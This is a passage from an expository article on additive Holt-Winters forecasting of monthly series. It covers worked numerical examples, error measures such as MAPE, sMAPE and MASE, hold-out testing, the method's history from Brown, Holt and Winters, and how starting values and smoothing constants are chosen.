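# Additive Holt-Winters forecasts of monthly series, and how their errors grow when the trend changes

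## Monthly series, twelve-month forecasts and measures of error

Additive Holt-Winters smoothing forecasts series that have a trend and a yearly pattern, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's unemployment. Charles Holt described its basis in 1957, Peter Winters published on the seasonal method in 1960, and statistical packages still include it. The method uses only the past values of the series. It keeps running estimates of the series' level, its trend and how much each calendar month differs from the rest, and it forecasts by extending the latest trend in a straight line. This works well while growth is steady, but when growth flattens, the forecast keeps rising and can be far too high by the twelfth month.

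### An invented series

In this example, a shop has sales near 1,000 a month, which grow by 10 a month and dip every January. The owner has three years of figures ending in December. Real sales would also vary at random, but leaving that out makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

The *level* is the current height of the series with the seasonal pattern removed. It is 1,000 in the last December. The *slope* is the change in the level per month, here 10, and the trend is the path that the level follows. A *seasonal term* is the amount added to the level for a given calendar month. It is −110 for January and +10 for every other month, so the twelve terms sum to zero. Sales in the last December were therefore 1,000 + 10 = 1,010. In January of that year, the level was 890 and sales were 890 − 110 = 780.

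That last December is the *forecast origin*, the last month whose data the forecast uses. The *horizon*, written h, is the number of months from the origin to the month in question. An additive Holt-Winters forecast is the level at the origin, plus h times the slope, plus the seasonal term of the target month:

- next January (h = 1): 1,000 + 10 − 110 = 900
- next December (h = 12): 1,000 + 120 + 10 = 1,130

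The error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a forecast that is too high has a negative error. Some textbooks use the opposite sign. A *one-step error* is the error of a forecast made one month earlier. Each month the method adds a share of the latest one-step error to the level, the slope and the seasonal term. These shares are the smoothing constants α, β and γ.

### Seasonal swings of fixed size, or in proportion

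The additive version puts the shop's January 110 below the level, whatever the level is. The multiplicative version uses a ratio instead. In lecture slides from Duke University, Nau explains that a January index of 89 means January should be 89% of the monthly average for the surrounding year. At a level of 1,000, that ratio gives 890, the same as the additive version. Next January, at a level of 1,010, the two versions differ by about one unit. Once the level has doubled to 2,000, the additive version gives 1,890 and the multiplicative version 1,780.

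The additive version suits seasonal swings that stay about the same size, and the multiplicative version suits swings that widen as the level rises. The two are therefore hard to tell apart on a short, slow-growing series, but not on a long or fast-growing one. *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method*, a section of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, applies both to the number of nights that foreign tourists spent in Australia each quarter from 2005 to 2015. The swings in those data grow with the level, and the multiplicative version fits them better. It forecasts 83.8 million nights for the peak first quarter of 2017, against 78.9 million from the additive version, and 52.5 million for the low second quarter, against 54.4 million.

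Some series suit neither the additive nor the multiplicative version. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, plotted seven monthly economic series. The seasonal swings in Canadian manufacturing output grew with the mean, as the multiplicative version assumes. In Canadian hourly earnings they shrank as the mean rose, which neither version allows for. The number of television licences lost its seasonal pattern after four or five years, and when Chatfield dropped the seasonal factors from that forecast, the mean squared error in the test months fell by more than half.

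Chatfield noted that automatic systems usually applied the multiplicative version to every series. Many published "Holt-Winters" results are therefore for multiplicative seasonality and may not apply to the additive method.

### Testing on months held back

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate. With the right starting values, additive Holt-Winters fits all three years of the shop's sales exactly. But if growth stops the following month, its twelve-month forecast is 120 too high.

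A close fit to past data doesn't show that a model will forecast the next twelve months well. A model with enough parameters can fit any past perfectly, as *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of the Hyndman and Athanasopoulos textbook, points out. The errors left over from fitting are also one-step errors, while a planner who needs next December's figure cares about errors at a longer horizon. The same section shows the error of a simple forecast of Google's share price growing steadily as the horizon lengthens from one day to eight.

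The remedy is a hold-out test, in which the forecaster fits the method to the earlier months, forecasts the later ones, and compares the forecasts with the actual values. *Forecasting competitions*, a chapter of a textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, gives an example with three years of demand data, where the forecasters receive the first two years and the third is kept back. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* suggests holding back about a fifth of the sample, and preferably at least as many months as the longest forecast horizon. A fifth of the shop's data is only seven months, so the forecaster keeps back twelve to match the horizon.

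Information from the test months can leak into a forecast unnoticed. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), by Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, warns against smoothing or decomposing the whole series before dividing it into training and test months. This applies to Holt's method, which is Holt-Winters without the seasonal terms, because forecasters often run it on deseasonalised data. If they estimate the seasonal pattern from all the months, the forecast is partly based on the test data.

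A test from a single origin gives one twelve-month forecast per series. Svetunkov's *Rolling Origin* (2025) notes that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model appear better than a more appropriate one in such a test. With a rolling origin, the forecaster repeats the test from each successive month. Four years of data with the first origin at month 24 allow thirteen twelve-month forecasts, the last from month 36. These forecasts are not independent, because their periods overlap and one slump can worsen most of them.

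Forecasting competitions commonly use a single origin and many series. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* accepts that this may be enough when the series cover different calendar dates, because no single boom or recession then affects all the errors. With either a single or a rolling origin, the aim is to collect a large sample of forecast errors and compare the method with reasonable alternatives, as Armstrong (2001) sets out in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*. Even a rolling-origin test will badly understate future errors if a series breaks abruptly in the future and never did so in the available data.

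### Absolute and percentage errors

If the shop's growth stops at the origin, the level stays at 1,000 and next December's sales are 1,010, compared with the forecast of 1,130.

- The absolute error is 120.
- The absolute percentage error is 120 / 1,010, or 11.9%. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is the average of such figures.
- The symmetric version divides by the average of actual and forecast: 120 / 1,070, or 11.2%. sMAPE is the average of these.

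Over all twelve months, the mean absolute error is 65, the MAPE 6.4% and the sMAPE 6.2%. The error grows steadily from 10 in January to 120 in December, so an average over months one to twelve is a poor guide to the error at month twelve.

Percentage errors can be compared between a series in the thousands and one in the tens, but MAPE divides by the actual value, so the same miss counts for more when the actual is low. Suppose next December's figure is equally likely to be 1,130 (growth continues) or 1,010 (growth stops). A wrong forecast misses by 120 in either case, but the percentage error is 11.9% (120 / 1,010) if the forecast was too high and 10.6% (120 / 1,130) if it was too low. The low forecast therefore has the lower expected MAPE, although both have the same expected absolute error.

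The effect is severe when errors are large. *Error measures*, from the same book as *Forecasting competitions*, illustrates this with rolls of a die, which average 3.5. A constant forecast of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71%, while a constant forecast of 2 has an expected MAPE of 52%, so anyone whose bonus depends on MAPE has a reason to forecast low.

sMAPE removes that imbalance and brings in another. If the actual is 1,010, a forecast that is 120 too high scores 11.2%, and one that is 120 too low scores 12.6%. Methods that overshoot therefore get slightly gentler treatment under sMAPE than methods that undershoot by the same amount, which is worth remembering when a straight-line trend is on trial.

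Both measures also work poorly when actual values are near zero. MAPE is undefined when the actual is zero, and sMAPE is then 200% for any positive forecast. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, reviews these and other defects and concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous". A shop selling 1,000 units a month doesn't have this problem with zeros, and his conclusion seems harsh in that case.

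Forecasters cannot ignore MAPE and sMAPE, because the best-known comparisons of forecasting methods rely on them. MAPE was the main measure in the M-competition of 1982, and the M3-competition of 2000 used sMAPE. There is some doubt about how the M3 organisers computed sMAPE. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman lists several conflicting definitions and reports that none of them reproduces the published figures.

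### The seasonal naive forecast as yardstick

An error of 6% is hard to judge without knowing the error of a trivial method on the same data. For seasonal data the usual trivial method is the seasonal naive forecast, which *Low-hanging fruit*, also from the Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen book, defines as the latest observation from the same point in the seasonal cycle. For monthly sales, the forecast for next January is last January's sales. The method has no parameters to estimate and can be hard to beat on strongly seasonal data. In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, its MAPE for Australian quarterly beer production is 3.2%, against 14.2% for repeating the last observed quarter.

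For the shop, in the year when growth stops, the two forecasts compare like this:

| Month | Horizon | Actual | Additive Holt-Winters | Error | Seasonal naive | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 890 | 900 | −10 | 780 | 110 |
| March | 3 | 1,010 | 1,040 | −30 | 920 | 90 |
| June | 6 | 1,010 | 1,070 | −60 | 950 | 60 |
| December | 12 | 1,010 | 1,130 | −120 | 1,010 | 0 |

Holt-Winters is more accurate through May, the two methods tie in June, and the naive forecast is more accurate from July on. Over the year, the naive forecast has the lower mean absolute error, 55 against 65. If growth had continued, Holt-Winters would have been exactly right and the naive forecast 120 too low in every month. The ranking depends on what the trend did after the origin and on which horizons the tester counts.

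In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) advised against all the measures used in the M and M3 competitions and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a method's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast over the fitting data. In the seasonal form, the naive forecast repeats the value from a year earlier, so the shop's divisor is 120, because every month sold 120 more than the same month the year before. Holt-Winters has a mean absolute error of 65 and therefore a MASE of 65 / 120, or 0.54. A method can score below one and still do worse than the naive forecast in the test year, as Holt-Winters did here against the naive forecast's 0.46.

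### Averaging over many series

Comparisons of methods usually cover hundreds or thousands of series, and the tester has to summarize the errors in one figure. The choice of figure can change the result. If method A has percentage errors of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 44 on five series, and method B has errors of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, then B has the lower mean error (7.4% against 12%) but A has the lower median (4% against 7%).

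Both answers are valid. The median describes the typical series and is barely affected by the one very bad forecast, which outweighs the four good ones in the mean. Method A's errors are what one might expect from a straight-line trend when growth collapses in one series out of five, so a report that gives only medians can hide the failure that matters most at long horizons. A stock planner who has to pay for the unsold goods would want the mean as well.

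Holt-Winters is most often compared with ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models. These typically replace a trending series with the changes from one month, or one year, to the next, and predict each change from recent changes and recent forecast errors. ARIMA is a class of models, so the forecaster, or nowadays a program, has to choose a suitable one for each series.

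## The method of Holt and Winters, 1957 to 1960

### From submarines to spare parts

Holt-Winters is one of the exponential smoothing methods, which originated in the Second World War. In 1944 the US Navy assigned Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst, to build a model for tracking submarines. According to Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2005), the model worked inside a mechanical computing device that estimated the target's velocity and the angle at which a destroyer should fire its depth charges.

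In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to data recorded at intervals, such as monthly demand, and developed versions for trends and seasonal patterns. An early use was forecasting demand for spare parts in the Navy's stores. The method needed much less stored data than the moving averages it replaced, and the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems during the 1950s. The International Institute of Forecasters called Brown "the father of exponential smoothing" in its obituary, *Robert G Brown 1923–2013* (2013).

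Charles Holt, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, worked independently of Brown but also with Navy funding, from the logistics branch of the Office of Naval Research. His way of handling trends was similar to Brown's, but his way of handling seasons was different. In a short memoir, Holt (2004) wrote that he was responding to a widespread need for a feasible way to forecast sales of individual products. He described the method in a 1957 memorandum to the Office of Naval Research. Many authors cited the memorandum, but its full text remained unpublished for 47 years, until the *International Journal of Forecasting* reprinted it as Holt (2004). It covers series with no trend, an additive trend or a multiplicative trend, and with no seasons, additive seasons or multiplicative seasons, so the additive version seems to be as old as the method itself.

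Peter Winters was Holt's student, according to Goodwin's *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing* (2010). Winters published a paper in *Management Science* in April 1960 that tested Holt's methods on real sales figures. The paper made the method widely known, and the method has carried both men's names since.

### Why the forecasts had to be cheap

Winters wrote *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (1960) for companies that were starting to use computers to control their stock. Their rules for when to reorder an item and how much to order required a forecast of its near-term sales. A company might stock tens or even hundreds of thousands of items and need new forecasts every month or week.

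This ruled out anything that needed an expert's attention for each item. A clerk or a machine had to be able to follow the procedure by rote, store only a few numbers per item, and enter the latest sales figure easily. Winters left out prices, advertising and competing products because someone would have to model them separately for each application.

### Simple exponential smoothing

The simplest version of the method has a level but no slope and no seasonal terms. Each month the forecaster takes a weighted average of the latest sales figure and the old level:

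new level = α × actual + (1 − α) × old level

The new level is the forecast for every later month. If α is 0.3, the old level is 1,000 and the month's sales are 1,050, then the new level is 0.3 × 1,050 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,015.

The old level came from the same calculation a month earlier, so it already depends on all the earlier sales figures. In the new level, the latest month has a weight of 0.3, the month before has 0.21, the month before that has 0.147, and so on, with each weight 0.7 times the last. The weights shrink exponentially, which is why the method is called exponential smoothing. The latest twelve months together have 98.6% of the weight.

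With exponential smoothing, the forecaster stores only the level for each item, because it sums up the past monthly figures. A twelve-month moving average weights the last twelve months equally, and the forecaster has to store all twelve figures to drop the oldest when a new one arrives. For 10,000 items, that means storing 120,000 numbers, against 10,000 for exponential smoothing.

The same calculation has a shorter form. The forecast for the month was the old level, so the one-step error is the actual value minus the old level, and

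new level = old level + α × error

In the example the error is 50, and 1,000 + 0.3 × 50 is again 1,015. Forecasters call this the error-correction form.

Winters advised a small α when the mean of the series changes slowly, so that old observations keep their influence, and a larger α when the mean changes quickly. If α is too large, the level follows every random movement in sales.

### Adding the slope

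Simple smoothing always lags behind a series that grows. Suppose sales rise by exactly 10 a month and α is 0.3. The level rises each month by 0.3 times the error, so it keeps pace with sales only once the error reaches 10 / 0.3, or about 33. From then on, every one-month forecast is about 33 too low. The method also forecasts the same value for every future month, so the twelve-month forecast misses another eleven months of growth and is about 143 too low.

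Holt's remedy was to estimate the slope as well. Before taking the weighted average, the forecaster adds the old slope to the old level, since that is where the level should have arrived by now:

new level = α × actual + (1 − α) × (old level + old slope)

The slope is itself a weighted average, of the latest change in the level and the old slope:

new slope = β′ × (new level − old level) + (1 − β′) × old slope

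Here β′ is the constant in Holt's weighted-average form. Including the slope in the forecast removes the lag of 33 when growth is steady.

Brown's trend-smoothing method, which many packages still offer, uses one constant for both the level and the slope. Holt's method uses a separate constant for each, so a forecaster can let the level change quickly while the slope stays almost fixed.

### Adding the seasonal terms

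Winters also considered a version with seasonal factors but no slope, and explained that on a series with a long upward trend, the seasonal factors begin to make up for the missing slope. His factors were ratios that should sum to 12 for monthly data, but in this case they soon sum to more. If the series has shorter upswings and downswings, each factor absorbs the effect of the trend at the time it was last revised, a year ago, and carries that into this year's forecast. A separate slope keeps the growth out of the seasonal factors.

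In the additive version, the forecaster subtracts last year's seasonal term from the sales figure before updating the level. The new seasonal term is a weighted average of the old one and the month's sales minus the new level. The symbols are y for the actual value, L for the level, b for the slope, s for the seasonal term and e for the one-step error. The subscript t marks the current month, and t−12 marks the same month a year earlier.

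| | Weighted-average form | Error-correction form |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Lₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋₁₂) + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁) | Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ |
| Slope | bₜ = β′(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β′)bₜ₋₁ | bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βeₜ |
| Seasonal term | sₜ = γ′(yₜ − Lₜ) + (1 − γ′)sₜ₋₁₂ | sₜ = sₜ₋₁₂ + γeₜ |

Holt and Brown wrote their methods in the weighted-average form. Gardner notes that this form is still widely used, although the error-correction form is simpler and gives the same forecasts. Both forms appear in *Equations for the Smoothing Models*, part of the documentation for the SAS statistical software.

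The two forms give the same forecasts only if the constants are converted:

- β = α × β′. The level has just changed by the old slope plus α times the error. The slope equation takes a share β′ of that change, so only α × β′ of the error reaches the slope.
- γ = (1 − α) × γ′. The new level has already absorbed α times the error. What remains between the month's sales and the new level is the old seasonal term plus (1 − α) times the error, and the seasonal equation takes a share γ′ of that.

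Since β′ and γ′ normally lie between 0 and 1, β lies between 0 and α, and γ between 0 and 1 − α.

Anyone comparing published constants has to make this conversion and check what each letter means. Gardner complains of an "appalling variety of notation" in this literature. Winters wrote A for the level, B for the seasonal factor and C for the slope. Chatfield kept that order with Greek letters, so his β is the seasonal constant. Gardner and SAS use α, γ and δ for level, slope and season.

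For monthly data, the method stores 14 numbers per item: one level, one slope and twelve seasonal terms. Each month the new level and slope replace the old ones, and the new seasonal term replaces the one for the same month last year, so the total stays at 14.

### One month's update

Another shop has the same level and growth as the one in the earlier example but a smaller January drop. In December the level is 1,000, the slope is 10 and the January term is −40. The constants are α = 0.3, β = 0.03 and γ = 0.1. The forecast for January is 1,000 + 10 − 40 = 970. Actual sales are 950, so the error is −20.

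- New level: 1,000 + 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1,004
- New slope: 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 9.4
- New January term: −40 − 0.1 × 20 = −42

The weighted-average form gives the same results. The constants convert to β′ = 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1 and γ′ = 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7. The level is 0.3 × 990 + 0.7 × 1,010 = 1,004, and the slope is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. The January term is 1/7 × (950 − 1,004) + 6/7 × (−40) = −42.

The new level and the new January term add up to 962, which is closer to the actual 950 than the forecast of 970 was but still 12 too high. In effect, the method treats those 12 units as random variation that does not help predict later values.

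Next January is now twelve months away, and its forecast is 1,004 + 12 × 9.4 − 42 = 1,074.8. In December it was thirteen months away, and the forecast was 1,000 + 13 × 10 − 40 = 1,090. One error of 20 has therefore lowered the forecast by 15.2. The level accounts for 6 of that, because it is 1,004 instead of the 1,010 expected from December's level and slope. The slope accounts for 7.2, because it is 0.6 lower in each of twelve months. The January term accounts for the other 2.

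The effect on nearer months is smaller:

| Month forecast | Horizon | From the level | From the slope | From the seasonal term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1 | −6 | −0.6 | 0 | −6.6 |
| July | 6 | −6 | −3.6 | 0 | −9.6 |
| December | 11 | −6 | −6.6 | 0 | −12.6 |
| Next January | 12 | −6 | −7.2 | −2 | −15.2 |

A forecast h months ahead, for h up to 12, is the level plus h times the slope plus one seasonal term. The latest error therefore changes that forecast by (α + hβ) times the error, plus γ times the error when h is 12. With these constants, next month's forecast changes by 33% of the latest error, and the forecast for the same month next year changes by 76%. A change of 0.6 in the slope has the same effect on the forecast ten months ahead as a change of 6 in the level, and a greater effect beyond that.

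For horizons beyond twelve months, the forecaster reuses the same seasonal terms, so the forecast for the January after next is 1,004 + 24 × 9.4 − 42.

In the multiplicative version, the seasonal ratio multiplies the sum of the level and the projected growth, so the effect of the trend on a forecast depends on the month. In Goodwin's example, the level is 500, the slope is 5 and March has a ratio of 1.2, so the forecast for March, two months ahead, is (500 + 10) × 1.2 = 612. The two months of growth add 12 units to this forecast, though they raise the level by only 10.

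### Noise, outliers and seasonal terms that drift

The method makes the same adjustment whether January's shortfall was a chance event or the start of a slowdown. If it was chance and February's sales return to the old path, the February forecast is 6.6 too low, and this error restores about 2 units to the level and 0.2 to the slope. The forecast for next January rises from 1,074.8 to 1,079.0, still 11 short of the original 1,090, because the effect of a single bad month takes several months to fade.

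A freak month does far more damage, because the method adjusts its forecasts in proportion to the error. In Goodwin's example, an item has forecast sales of 400 and actual sales of 700, when errors normally have a standard deviation of 30. With the constants above, that error of 300 would raise the forecast for the same month next year by 228.

Goodwin describes a remedy that Gelper, Fried and Croux published in 2010. If the error is larger than some threshold, such as two standard deviations, the program replaces the sales figure with one at the threshold, here 460. The error is then 60, and next year's forecast rises by about 46. In tests on simulated and real data with outliers, this version was more accurate than ordinary Holt-Winters, and it also did well on data without them. Its weakness is that it at first treats a real jump in sales as an outlier.

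The update also leaves the seasonal terms slightly out of balance. If the twelve terms summed to zero in December, they sum to −2 after January's term falls from −40 to −42. Gardner explains that this always happens, because the method revises only one term a month, and that it led to long-standing confusion about whether to rebalance the terms.

Gardner reports that Lawton found in 1998 that the additive version gives the same forecasts without rebalancing. The level and the seasonal terms are each slightly off, but their errors cancel, and the slope is right. If a forecaster corrects only the seasonal terms, and only occasionally, the forecasts are biased until the level adjusts. Subtracting from the level whatever is added to each seasonal term avoids this bias. Here that means raising each seasonal term by 2/12, or about 0.17, and lowering the level by the same amount, which leaves the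 forecast for next January at 1,074.8.

### What Winters tested

Winters used the multiplicative version because he thought seasonal swings in proportion to sales were more common than swings of a fixed size. His results are therefore evidence about a closely related method, not about additive Holt-Winters itself.

Winters also updated the seasonal ratios differently from Holt's memorandum. Holt divided the month's sales by the old level plus the old slope, while Winters divided them by the new level. Gardner cites an analysis by Koehler and colleagues that found the difference is small as long as all three constants are below about 0.3. In the additive version, the choice doesn't affect the forecasts because it only rescales the seasonal constant.

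He had three series:

- seven years of monthly sales of a cooking utensil, from the central warehouse of Wearever, a subsidiary of the Aluminum Company of America
- five years of two-monthly sales of paint in one colour and one can size, from a district warehouse of Pittsburgh Plate Glass
- seven years of monthly figures for cellars dug for the prefabricated houses of Admiral Homes, a Pennsylvania firm

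Winters used the first three years of the utensil and cellar series, and the first two years of the paint series, to obtain starting values. He then forecast the rest of each series one period ahead, updating the estimates as he went. This gave 48 errors for utensils, 48 for cellars and 18 for paint. He measured accuracy by the standard deviation of these errors, which gives large errors more weight because it is calculated from their squares.

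The method had two rivals. One forecast sales as the average of the last two periods, with no allowance for season or trend. The other multiplied average sales over the past year by a seasonal factor, which it revised once a year. These seasonal factors can carry some of the trend, which makes the second method a stronger rival than it looks. If a shop's monthly sales have reached 1,000 and are growing by 10 a month, the average of the past twelve months is 945 and next month's level is 1,010. A typical factor therefore settles at about 1.07, which makes up the difference as long as that growth continues.

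| Standard deviation of one-step errors | Cooking utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |
| Yearly average times seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| Winters, one set of constants for all three | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |
| Winters, best constants for each series | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |

With the best constants for each series, the errors of Winters's method were 6% smaller than those of the yearly average for the utensil, 14% smaller for paint and 16% smaller for cellars. The two-period average, which ignores the seasons, did much worse. Winters reported that his method needed less storage than the yearly average but took slightly longer to compute. For each monthly item, the yearly average stores 24 numbers (twelve past sales figures and twelve seasonal factors), while Winters's method stores 14.

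Even the best constants left large errors. Winters estimated that about 65% of the forecasts would fall within 31% of actual sales for the utensil, 38% for paint and 26% for cellars. These are single products at single warehouses, where monthly sales usually vary much more than national economic series do.

The comparison favoured Winters's method because he chose its constants using the same test months on which he compared the methods. He tried many combinations on an IBM 650 computer and kept those with the smallest errors. For the utensil he began with 216 combinations and then searched more finely around the best of them. The yearly average had fixed weights and was not tuned in this way. Some of the 6% advantage on the utensil could come from tuning on the test months, which is not allowed in a modern hold-out test.

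The row with one set of constants for all three series is a fairer guide, though Winters picked that set on the test months too. With weights of 0.2 for the level, 0.4 for the seasonal factor and 0.1 for the slope, the method still beat the yearly average on every series, by 4%, 12% and 2%. He found three such sets, all close together. Only the margin for paint looks comfortable, and it rests on 18 forecasts.

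Winters published no errors for longer horizons. He did try a measure that combined the errors at one, two and three periods ahead, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but it favoured about the same constants, so he kept to the one-step errors. That was reasonable for stock control, where a company reorders often and needs accuracy mainly for the coming period. But in the one-month update above, the slope accounted for less than a tenth of the change in next month's forecast and almost half of the change in the forecast for the same month next year, so one-step errors test the slope very little. Winters also gave no separate test of his claim that the method responds faster to sudden shifts.

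The best weights differed considerably from one series to another. For the cellars they were 0.4 for the level and zero for both the seasonal factor and the slope, so the method did best when it never revised the seasonal pattern and growth rate estimated from the first three years. Winters reasoned that neither had changed much, so new estimates would not help. For the utensil the best weights were 0.1 for the level, 0.5 for the seasonal factor and 0.3 for the slope. In error-correction form, the slope weight is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, the same as in the worked example.

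The errors hardly changed when the weights varied near their best values, and Winters concluded that one set of weights could serve a large class of products. Weights far from the best values could make the method fail completely. With weights of 0.2 for the level, 0.8 for the seasonal factor and 1.0 for the slope, the standard deviation of the errors for the utensil was 20,850, more than forty times the best result.

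## Choosing the starting values and smoothing constants

Each month's update starts from the previous month's estimates, so the forecaster has to supply the first level, slope and twelve seasonal terms, as well as α, β and γ. Winters took his starting values from the first two or three years of each series and chose the constants by searching hundreds of combinations. Later forecasters tried starting rules that needed less computation and other ways of fitting. They found that most of these choices have little effect on forecasts one month ahead, but some greatly affect forecasts twelve months ahead.

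### The first level, slope and seasonal terms

One year of data is not enough to separate growth from seasonality. If sales rise from January to December, either could be the cause, and the two can't be told apart until the next January. The worked additive example in Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Winters' Method* has this problem because it takes the starting level and slope from a regression line through the first twelve months. The series peaks in the sixth month and is close to zero by the tenth, so the line falls by 26 a month. But the series averages 432 in the first year and 676 in the second, a rise of about 20 a month. For the starting seasonal terms, Minitab fits another line to 24 months and averages the two deviations from it for each calendar month. That line rises by 3.9 a month, so the starting slope and the starting seasonal terms are based on different trends.

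Yearly averages avoid the problem because each one covers a full seasonal cycle. The invented shop from the first example averages 705 a month in its first year and 825 in its second, and dividing the difference by 12 gives the correct slope of 10 a month. The 705 is the level at the middle of the first year, 5.5 months before December, so the level in the first December is 705 + 5.5 × 10 = 760.

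Paul Newbold and Clive Granger used a simpler rule in a 1974 comparison of forecasting methods. They set the starting level to the first year's average and the starting slope to zero, and they calculated the seasonal factors by comparing each month with that average. In additive form, this rule gives the shop a starting level of 705 and a January term of 540 − 705 = −165, when the true term is −110. The first forecast for the next January is then 705 − 165 = 540, which equals last January's sales and is 120 too low. The seasonal terms include the growth within the year, and the updates have to move it into the slope.

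Other rules use even less data, such as taking the first observation as the level and the average of two early month-to-month changes as the slope. If the shop's sales varied at random with a standard deviation of 50, that slope would have a standard error of 50 a month, five times the true growth, compared with 0.8 for the slope of a regression line through 36 deseasonalised months. Backcasting runs the method from the latest month to the earliest and uses the final estimates as starting values, with the sign of the slope reversed.

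Joint estimation fits the starting values together with the smoothing constants. For additive Holt-Winters on monthly data, this means estimating 16 numbers: a level, a slope, eleven seasonal terms (the twelfth follows because all twelve sum to zero) and three smoothing constants. Gardner notes that this can take a lot of computing time.

Two years is therefore a practical minimum, and more is better because seasonal terms adjust slowly. The method revises the January term only once a year. If it keeps 6/7 of the old term each time, as in the earlier one-month example, the starting term still has a weight of 46% after five Januaries.

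### Least squares and maximum likelihood

The usual method is to choose the constants that give the smallest sum of squared one-step errors. The program tries a set of constants, runs through the series, adds up the squared errors and tries another set. Chatfield left the first two or three years out of the sum, so that poor starting values would have less influence on the choice.

This is also a maximum likelihood fit if the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. For n errors, the logarithm of the likelihood is then

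constant − n ln σ − (sum of squared errors) / (2σ²)

The likelihood depends on the smoothing constants only through the sum of squared errors, so the constants with the smallest sum make the data most likely, whatever the value of σ. If the errors grow with the level of the series, minimizing the sum is no longer equivalent to maximizing the likelihood. Statistical models from the 1990s and later allow for that case.

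Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, so one unusual month can influence the constants. Gardner therefore recommends also trying a fit that minimises absolute errors. Chatfield tried this on seven series and found almost no difference.

When the method includes a slope or seasonal terms, the sum of squared errors can have several local minima, and a search that only moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Gardner advises starting the search from several points. He also reports a test on 261 telecommunications series in which Fildes and colleagues compared arbitrary constants, constants fitted once, and constants refitted at every forecast origin. Refitting each time gave the most accurate forecasts.

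When a series is short, the smoothing constants remain uncertain no matter how good the search is. *The Simulacrum* (2026) compares ways of estimating α in simple exponential smoothing on a million simulated series of 16 observations. A neural estimator had the smallest worst-case error across the possible values of α. Better estimators of this kind get closer to the true constant, but a real series may not have a true constant.

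### Constants that give old data more weight than new

Most programs keep the smoothing constants, in weighted-average form, between 0 and 1. This range is too narrow for some methods and too wide for others. In simple smoothing, the old level has a weight of 1 − α, so its influence dies out for any α between 0 and 2. Chatfield found that the best α for a series of yields on government securities was 1.36. The old level then has a weight of −0.36, and the weights on past months alternate in sign as they shrink.

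In monthly Holt-Winters, some smoothing constants between 0 and 1 make a month's influence on the forecast grow as the month gets older. Statisticians call such a model non-invertible. According to Gardner, constants in this range don't cause the problem in simple smoothing, Holt's method or quarterly seasonal methods. In monthly methods, it usually happens when a constant is close to 0 or 1, or when the slope or seasonal constant is larger than the level constant.

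Winters got his worst result for the cooking utensil with weights of 0.2 for the level, 0.8 for the seasonal factor and 1.0 for the slope. His version was multiplicative, but the same weights also fail in the additive version. Combining the three updating equations into one for the one-step errors shows that a past month's influence grows by about 3.6% each month, or by half in a year. With the other two weights unchanged, the slope weight must be below about 0.5 for that influence to fade.

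*Parameter space of the Holt-Winters' model* (Archibald, 1990) examined 406 monthly series and found that reasonable ways of fitting the multiplicative version could choose constants outside the region where the additive version is stable. The forecasts then depended far more on the distant past than on recent months, and they were poor. Restricting the search to part of the stable region avoided the problem and improved the forecasts. *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models* (Hyndman, Akram and Archibald, 2007) confirmed that keeping all the constants between 0 and 1 does not guarantee a stable method. A program can check the fitted constants against the exact limits of the stable region after the search.

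### Seasonal terms that no longer sum to zero

The seasonal terms drift away from a zero sum, as the one-month update showed, and a forecaster who resets them has to adjust the level too. Archibald and Koehler found a simple way to do both, which Gardner describes. The program keeps a running total C and adds γe/12 to it each month, where e is the one-step error. C is then always one-twelfth of the sum of the seasonal terms, because each update changes that sum by γe. At any time the forecaster can add C to the level and subtract it from all twelve terms. A forecast h months ahead becomes

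(level + C) + h × slope + (seasonal term − C)

and the two Cs cancel. Later forecasts don't change either, because the next error is the same and so are the shares of it that the method adds to each estimate.

Chatfield recommended resetting the seasonal terms after each year without a matching change to the level. Lawton later found that this kind of correction biases the forecasts. In the additive version, the seasonal terms need correcting only if the forecaster reports the level or the seasonal pattern. Archibald and Koehler tested 401 monthly series and found 12 in which the uncorrected estimates were off by more than 5%. Leaving the terms uncorrected can cause more trouble in the multiplicative version. Chatfield once investigated why a company's forecasts were "blowing up" and found that its program applied a multiplicative method to additive data and never normalised the factors.

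### Newbold and Granger, and Chatfield's reply

Newbold and Granger compared Holt-Winters with the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies each series, chooses and fits an ARIMA model, and checks the remaining errors. Simmons (1985), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Forecasting System that Incorporates ARIMA Modeling*, describes their sample as 106 series of economic data and company sales. For the seasonal series, Newbold and Granger used multiplicative Holt-Winters with no human adjustment.

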